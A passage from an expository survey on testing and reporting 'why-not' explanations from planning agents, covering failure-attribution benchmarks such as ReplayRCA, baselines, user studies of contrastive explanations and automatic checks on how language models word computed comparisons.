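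The list should include foils that make no difference, such as buying the same train ticket on another website. The Diplomacy study changed a player's orders and used the game's rules engine to find changes that left the resulting board the same. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol, predicted a difference in 40% to 60% of these cases. When the researchers also gave the models the other players' orders, the rate fell to about 30% for the two models they had trained on the game and rose above 80% for the two they had only prompted. A why-not system that made this error would give the user a reason for a difference that doesn't exist.

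Foils that beat the agent's plan are harder to find, particularly if the agent is good. If a solver has proved the plan optimal, no foil can beat it, so "not better" is always the right answer and a "better or worse" test is pointless. The tester needs plans with mistakes, which can come from a weaker agent or from an agent's less successful runs. A solver can then supply the better alternative.

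### A baseline that always defends the plan

Suppose the tester has 100 foils, of which 70 turn out worse than the agent's plan and 30 turn out as good or better. A system that answers "worse" every time is right 70% of the time without reading anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = (share right among the worse foils + share right among the others) / 2

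| System | Right on the 70 worse foils | Right on the other 30 | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "worse" | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Always gives in to the user | 0 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Method under test | 63 | 12 | 75% | 65% |

The method is right on 90% of the worse foils and 40% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. The 95% interval is roughly 56% to 74%, so the method does better than a system that ignores the question, which would score 50%. Its raw accuracy is 5 points higher than the always-defending system's, but that lead could easily be chance, since it comes from 12 foils that only the method got right and 7 that only the other system got right.

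Raw accuracy also depends on the mix of foils. If 80 of the 100 foils had been worse, the method and the constant answer would have tied at 80%, and with 90 the constant answer would have won, 90% to 85%. The method's balanced accuracy would have been 65% in both cases. The mix still matters to a user, because it affects how far she can trust an answer. This method's "worse" answers are right in 63 of 81 cases, or 78%, which is only a little above the 70% she could have assumed from the mix alone.

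*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the mix of test cases can affect how methods rank in a neighbouring field, where judges look for the step at which an agent's run went wrong. On one benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the failures that researchers had produced by inserting an error and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. For the same reason, a why-not test should report results separately for better, worse and equivalent foils.

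The always-defending system may not be the strongest simple baseline. A rule such as "worse, unless the alternative is cheaper", which uses only the prices, might do better. In the same neighbouring field, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend reporting each method's gain over the best rule that reads nothing. They choose that rule on one half of the data and score it on the other, so that its score isn't inflated by choosing it on the test cases.

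### ReplayRCA: testing whether a different action would have worked

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) is the nearest thing to a large test of such claims. Its agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they looked up orders, issued refunds and wrote to customers. In a typical task, the agent had to work out the compensation for a late delivery when an outdated policy was stored alongside the current one. A program checked the final state, and refunds had to be correct to the cent.

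The researchers collected failures from three small models. They kept a failure only if the agent had also failed at least two of three fresh attempts, and if it succeeded in no more than one of five continuations after repeating its own action. This left 62 failures, with an average of 66 steps. For each one:

1. A model reads the whole run. It learns that the run failed, but not why.
2. It names one step and one replacement action.
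3. A program restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier observation comes out identical, and carries out the replacement.
4. The original agent continues by itself, five times.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with the agent's original action. The paper calls this the placebo, and it does the same job as a control run.

score = share of successes with the replacement − share of successes with the original action

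In one run, the agent paid the refunds but got the email to the customer wrong. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a different email that led to success in all five continuations. The original action led to success in one of five, so these proposals scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a larger refund one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the original action at that step, so its proposal scored −60.

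The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover unaided. When the program repeated the original action at random steps, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Subtracting the placebo also changes how the models rank. Claude Sonnet 5.5's replacements led to success slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (46.8% against 45.5%), but Opus was ahead after the subtraction, 42.9 points to 38.4.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. None of the 78 pairwise differences between the 13 models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so their order means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised it. In a live track, where models watched runs as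 they happened and could step in once, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower than it did on finished runs.

The results also depend on chance in the diagnosis. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its total score changed by only 3.5 points, but it chose a different step for 26% of the failures, and its scores on individual failures changed by 21 points on average. Anyone testing why-not answers should therefore ask each question more than once.

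A user who asks "why not?" names an alternative, whereas in ReplayRCA the model has to search for one. The run is also known to have failed, so the model only has to find something that works and never has to recognise that an alternative would have been worse. Users, however, often ask about a plan that worked or that nobody has carried out yet. Each model writes a short diagnosis, but the benchmark scores only the step and the action, so a model could score well by choosing a good action for a wrong reason.

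Its data could still supply foils for a proper why-not test. The 13 models made 792 valid proposals, and Canale and Soulis have already measured the effects of each. Some rescued the run, some changed nothing and some made success less likely. A tester could give a why-not system each proposal and ask whether that proposal would have rescued the run. But the proposals cover only 62 runs, all of which had failed, so they wouldn't show how a system defends a good plan.

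### Scoring by labels

Most benchmarks for diagnosing agents score an answer by how well it matches a label. To create the label, a person or a model reads a failed run and marks the step where it went wrong, without running the alternative. A why-not test could also use labels, with graders deciding which reasons are correct, and would need far less computation than re-running agents.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared such labels with what happens when the agent continues. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to measure how its chance of success changed from step to step. Four strong language models labelled the first mistake in each run. The chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the labelled steps, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest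 drop. Apart from a pair of near-identical models, the two that agreed most often marked the same step in 21 of 57 runs. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that the researchers tested.

Some of these labels may still mark real mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake in nearly every run, its chance of success is already low before that step and doesn't fall further. Sixteen restarts on each side of a label can also miss a small drop. Even so, restarting the agent at a model's label lowered its expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, while restarting at the point the measurements indicated raised it from 0.44 to 0.57.

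A shortcut can also score well against labels. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule of always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed customer-service runs. All three sets come from their own collection, although Canale and Soulis describe the result as applying to existing benchmarks in general. On the hand-written part of an older benchmark, the same rule was right only 12% of the time. It did well on the three sets because most of those agents had given up, and the labelling convention puts the mistake at the point of giving up. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind the rule did about as well as guessing. The rule also did poorly in ReplayRCA, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 28.1 points when it had to choose the last step and 45.2 when it could choose any step.

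*Who&When Pro* (2026) has more reliable labels because its researchers caused the failures. They exactly replayed the start of a successful run, inserted an error and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks. *CatchBench* (2026), another benchmark, describes *Who&When Pro*'s labels as covering the responsible agent, the decisive step and the kind of failure.

However, inserting errors leaves traces that can reveal the faulty step. Xu and Gao examined the two agent systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agent's reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the faulty step in 95% of runs from one system and all 311 runs from the other. In the second system, the recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, reading the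 whole run, was right 58.8% of the time.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but they lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. The same could happen with why-not foils that a tester makes up, because foils designed to be bad may be recognisable from their wording. The tester can check by training a simple classifier on the questions alone, without the plans or prices. If it predicts the verdicts well, a high score on those foils doesn't show that a system worked out what the alternative would have done.

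### Comparing the ways of answering on the same foils

No published study appears to compare free-form, simulated and executed answers on the same foils. Experiments on the three methods use different tasks, foils and measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

The closest is Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* Their agent, built on Llama 3 8B, sets up a mobile-phone base station from an operator's written instructions, and the operator asks what would have happened with different instructions. The researchers found the true answer by running the network again with the new instructions and the same random numbers. They then compared three estimates on 100 cases:

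| Estimate | Error in data rate | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, with the original conditions inferred from the recorded run | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| New run on the network itself, with new random conditions | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Simulator, with new random conditions | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The simplified simulator came closer than the network itself because it was meant to reproduce the conditions of the original run, while the new run took place under different ones. The same problem arises when a user asks how the flight would have gone last Monday, when the roads were clear. Re-running the trip with typical traffic answers a slightly different question, so the tester has to decide whether the correct answer concerns that Monday or an average day. The study still leaves the main gap open, because the language model never answered in its own words without a run, the alternatives were changed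 instructions rather than changed actions, and the "real" network was itself a more detailed simulation.

*Verifying the Verifiers* compares levels of access on the same failures. Three models judged why coding runs had failed, using the transcript alone, with permission to read the files, or with a sandbox where they could run code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached an agreement of 0.833 with human judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.929. Running code helped some models more than others. Because the study scored the models against human labels, it doesn't show which form of access gives the most accurate account of an alternative.

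The missing comparison would test every method on the same fixed list of foils and score the four claims separately. It would also need a reference that no method had used. If ten re-runs produce an answer and the tester checks it against the same ten, the answer is right by construction, so the tester should make a larger set of new runs for the reference. A solver's answer has the same problem when the reference comes from the same formal model, and the tester can avoid it by running the solver's plan in the actual environment.

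## Reporting the comparison to the user

A checked comparison of the train and the flight consists of two plans with their costs, arrival times and scores. Before the user sees it, a program selects some of these figures and a language model or a template puts them into sentences. The selection or the wording can mislead her even if every figure is right.

### Two answers about the flight

When the agent replies in its own words, it might write:

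> The morning flight would have exceeded your budget once the taxi was included, so the evening train was the better choice.

An answer built from the solved comparison could be:

> The flight that lands at 08:00 was possible and would have been 45 cheaper, at 255 with the taxi against 300 for the train and hotel. But you would have reached the venue at 08:50, 50 minutes short of the two-hour margin in my instructions. Each missing minute counts as 1 under those instructions, so the flight comes out only 5 worse. The two would tie if the taxi ride took 45 minutes, and the flight is better if you are happy with a margin of less than 1 hour 55 minutes. I got these figures by planning the trip again with the flight required, so they don't show why I booked the train at the time.

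| Part of the answer | In its own words | From the comparison | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative | The morning flight | The flight that lands at 08:00 | The user can object if she meant another flight |
| Whether it was possible | No | Yes | She might otherwise rule out flying on her next trip |
| What favours it | Nothing | It is 45 cheaper | She probably asked because the flight looked cheap |
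| What counts against it | The budget | The arrival time | She can decide whether the margin matters to her, whereas a bigger budget would change nothing |
| How much worse it is | Not given | 5 | She learns that the choice was close |
| What could change the result | Not given | The taxi ride and the margin | She may know the taxi ride better than the agent does |
| Where the answer comes from | Not given | A new plan, not a record of the choice | She won't take the figures for the agent's reason |

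### Choosing the differences

The user doesn't need to hear what the two plans have in common. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) describe a system that finds the differences by subtraction. It recommends one of seven exercises for a fictional person and compares it with the one that most people would probably choose. For each feature, such as the person's goals, it calculates

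difference = weighted score of the recommendation − weighted score of the alternative

The weights come from an expert's choices. A positive difference favours the recommendation and a negative one favours the alternative. The system drops any feature with a difference of zero. GPT-4 then writes the explanation, beginning with whatever favours the alternative. In one example, 62-year-old Natalie wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The explanation starts with the point that resistance training may build more muscle, then gives flexibility as the reason for recommending pilates.

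In the trip example, cost favours the flight by 45 and arrival time favours the train by 50, so the train is ahead by 5. An answer that mentioned only arrival time would be true, but it would make the train seem ahead by 50.

The researchers tested these explanations on 628 people. Participants chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 with one kind of help or none, then for another five without help. The figures below are adjusted for how well participants did on the first five.

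| Help with the 14 middle choices | Right with help | Followed wrong advice | Right afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Recommendation with its reasons | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Comparison with the participant's own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |
| Comparison with a predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |

People learned more from comparisons with a predicted choice than from the recommendation's reasons alone. The comparison with their own choice is the closest to a why-not answer, but its advantage over the reasons alone (43% against 39%) wasn't statistically significant. Participants who saw that comparison also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted alternative. That effect may not carry over to users who ask for the comparison, because these participants hadn't requested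 the critique.

Comparisons didn't protect people from bad advice. Earlier studies had found that people are less likely to follow wrong advice if they choose first, but in this study they followed it 59% of the time. The researchers suggest that explanations are more persuasive when they address a person's own choice. If so, a well-worded answer based on a wrong comparison could lead the user to give up a better plan.

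### From a difference to a cause

"The flight arrives later" describes a difference, but the user may also want to know what made the plan worse. Krarup, Coles and colleagues studied how people explain this in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026). They gave 20 people four planning problems and the best plan for each. For each problem, they asked two questions, each about why an added constraint led to a worse plan or made the problem impossible.

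Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. In one problem, a satellite must take visible and infrared images. One participant described the difference, writing that the new plan uses two instruments and so has more steps. Another gave a cause, writing that one of the instruments can take only one type of image.

The researchers tested each reason by removing that detail from the problem and solving it again, with and without the added constraint. They call the simplified problem an abstraction. Two measures show what the removal does:

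convergence = 1 − (gap after removal / gap before removal)

perturbation = change in the best score of the original problem / its original best score

A convergence of 1 means the detail accounts for the whole gap, and a perturbation of 0 means the original problem's best score stays the same. The table gives these measures for the trip. Its last row is for a detail that is loosened instead of removed.

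| Change to the problem | Best score | Best score with the flight | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 305 | – | – |
| No budget limit | 300 | 305 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty for a late arrival | 255 | 255 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Taxi takes 45 minutes | 300 | 300 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the budget leaves the gap unchanged, so the budget can't be the cause. Removing the penalty closes the gap but also changes the best plan from the train to the flight. Shortening the taxi ride closes the gap without changing the train's score, and gives the user the smallest change that would have made the flight as good as the train.

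Of the 265 reasons participants gave, 159 closed the gap completely, 127 of them without changing the original score. Another 58 closed part of the gap, and 48 had no effect. Several people blamed the time it takes to switch on and calibrate the satellite's second instrument, although the satellite can do this while it is busy with other tasks. People's explanations are therefore more useful for deciding how to structure an answer than for deciding what it should say.

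They are also short. Of the 151 explanations that contained a testable reason, 71 gave one reason, 73 gave two or three, and 7 gave more. A program that lists every cause it finds can produce far more. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, explain a robot's choices by searching for changes that would have led to the alternative. For a simulated robot that runs memory exercises, the search found about 10 explanations per question on average and as many as 37. Each explanation is in a useful form because it gives both a reason and the change that would have reversed the choice. For example, the robot ended the exercise because the user's frustration was 0.8, and at 0.7 or below it would have repeated the sequence.

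LeMasurier (2024) cites earlier work in which users preferred short explanations, with details when they asked for them. For the trip, the first answer should probably include the 45 saved, the 50 minutes lost and the conclusion. The program can leave out the timetable and the taxi fare until the user asks for them.

### Naming the outcome and its uncertainty

The figures in the computed answer describe the best outcome under the foil. An answer about the agent's own outcome would use the re-runs:

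> I arranged the trip correctly in 24 of 40 test runs with the flight and in 36 of 40 with the train. The flight is most likely harder for me, with a success rate 12 to 48 percentage points lower. The usual mistake was booking a hotel you wouldn't need.

This answer tells her what to watch for if she lets the agent book the flight. To give its reason, the agent would instead quote the log entry that records why it rejected the flight. If there is no such entry, it should reply that it can't tell her why it passed over the flight.

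The two kinds of uncertainty also need different wording. The 5-point gap depends on how long the taxi ride takes, so the answer should give the ride time that would produce a tie. The 24 correct runs out of 40 are a sample, so the answer should give the number of runs and a range for the success rate. If the answer is only "The flight would probably be a little worse", the user can't tell which kind of uncertainty applies.

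### When the alternative is better

If the 07:10 flight had cost 240, it would have beaten the train by 15. In that case, the answer should begin, "Yes, the 07:10 flight would have been better by 15, and I missed it."

The flight can also be better because the user wants something the agent's instructions don't reflect. If she is happy with an hour before the meeting, the 08:00 flight beats the train, 255 to 300. The agent followed its rule correctly, so it should tell her that the flight suits her better and offer to change the margin, rather than apologise for a planning mistake.

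Buçinca and colleagues' study doesn't show how people react to such admissions, because its explanations always argued for the recommendation. When the simulated adviser was wrong, the predicted alternative was even worse. The researchers propose testing comparisons in which the alternative is better.

### Templates and language models

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use language models to handle the conversation and a planner to do the reasoning. Their example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but doesn't have time for both dinner and the match.

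1. A language-model agent sorts the question into a type, such as "why not", "what if" or "how", and identifies the goals it concerns. The interface shows the user how the system has understood her question.
2. A goal-conflict explainer finds the minimal sets of goals that can't all be met, which are minimal infeasible subsets made up of goals. It also finds the smallest sets of goals whose removal would solve the problem.
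3. Another agent puts the result into words, and shortens it if there are many conflicts. If the user asks how to find time for dinner, the answer is that she would need to cancel the match.

To answer a why-not question, the explainer looks for conflicts between the requested goal and goals the plan already meets. The other goals in a conflict are the obstacle. If there are no conflicts, the plan could have included the requested goal without giving up any of the others, and the user should be told so. If a conflict contains only the requested goal, that goal is impossible. These two results look similar in the explainer's output but mean opposite things, so a language model could easily confuse them.

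The researchers gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible activities and 224 conflicts among them. Each activity was worth points, and the best possible total was 27. Half the participants used the language-model interface. The others chose from ready-made questions and received the conflicts in simple template sentences.

The language-model group rated its interface significantly higher than the template group rated theirs for helping them improve their plans and making the task easier. But their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 points against 20.5, and ten people reached the maximum score compared with nine in the template group. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such link. This may be because more motivated participants both asked more questions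 and planned better.

However, Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found language-model explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. They mention the study in one sentence of their literature review, without giving its size or design, and they are proposing an alternative to language-model explanations.

The two findings may not conflict. In the robot system, the language model received a description of the robot's program and worked out the explanation itself. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, the language model only worded a result that the explainer had computed. Their template interface also listed every conflict, while the language model could summarise them, so people may have preferred the model's answers because they were shorter, not because of how they were worded. For a question about one flight, with two differences to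 report, a template may work just as well.

### Checking that the wording adds nothing

Neither user study settles whether language models word computed results accurately. Fouilhé and colleagues left the correctness of the summaries out of their evaluation. In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues limited GPT-4 to the computed differences, and the first author read its explanations to look for invented facts. An agent that answers thousands of questions needs an automatic check, which could work like this:

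1. The program lists the claims the answer may contain, such as the flight's cost of 255 and arrival at 08:50, and marks those it must contain, including whatever favours the flight.
2. A language model writes the answer from the list.
3. Another model reads only the finished answer and writes down every claim in it, including the causes and any advice.
4. The program compares these claims with the list. It rejects the answer if a claim is new, altered or missing.
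5. After two rejections, the program uses a template.

Searching the answer for the right numbers will miss some false or unsupported claims. "The flight costs 300 and the train 255" contains only correct figures, but swaps them. "The flight would have made you late" contains no figure and is false, because the user would arrive 70 minutes before the meeting. "The flight would have been more tiring" may be true, but nobody compared how tiring the two trips are.

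The model in step 3 can overlook an error, especially if it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. Operators can estimate how often this happens by inserting false claims into correct answers and counting how many the model misses.

A strict check would also reject helpful background. GPT-4 had to add facts such as "cardio helps with weight loss" because participants might not have understood the comparison without them. The program can allow background facts that come from the problem description, such as that the evening train requires a hotel. This limit may not exclude much, because in the study of how people explain plans, Krarup and colleagues traced 88.3% of the text to the problem, the question, the plans or reasoning about them.

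### Follow-up questions

The user's next question often builds on the answer. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, in *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), distinguish questions about the current plan from changes that lead to a new one. "Which minutes are you counting?" needs only the existing comparison, but "why not take the bus from the airport, then?" adds a constraint and needs a new one. Suppose the bus costs 10 and gets her to the venue at 09:30:

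| Question | What the program solves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Why not the morning flight? | Flight required | 305, against 300 for the train |
| Why not the bus from the airport? | Flight and bus required | 310 |
| What if an hour before the meeting is enough? | Flight and bus required, with a one-hour margin | 250, against 255 with the taxi and 300 for the train |

The last question changes the scoring rule, so the program has to solve the earlier plans again. An agent that reused the old scores would tell her that the bus is 5 worse than the taxi, when it is now 5 better. Showing her the current constraints would also let her remove one, for instance if she no longer insists on the bus.

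The agent has to recognise which questions need a new comparison. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that their system had identified the type and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the errors, the system either asked for a clarification it didn't need or answered from the existing explanation when it should have called the explainer. The wording check can limit the damage from the second kind of error, because without a new comparison the list contains no new claims.

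Half the conversations in the study ended after one question and one answer, although the average length was 4.3 turns. Suggested questions made up 61.7% of those asked, so an agent could suggest one below its first answer, such as "Would a shorter margin change this?"

If the user decides to adopt the alternative, the foil constraint becomes an ordinary requirement of the plan. The program should first compare the plans again from the present moment, because the why-not answer applied to the time before the agent bought anything. Suppose the train ticket is non-refundable but the hotel is free to cancel. Switching to the flight and bus would bring the total cost to 340 and the score to 370 with a one-hour margin. Keeping the train would still score 300. The agent should tell her that the flight would have suited her better, but she should keep the train for this trip.
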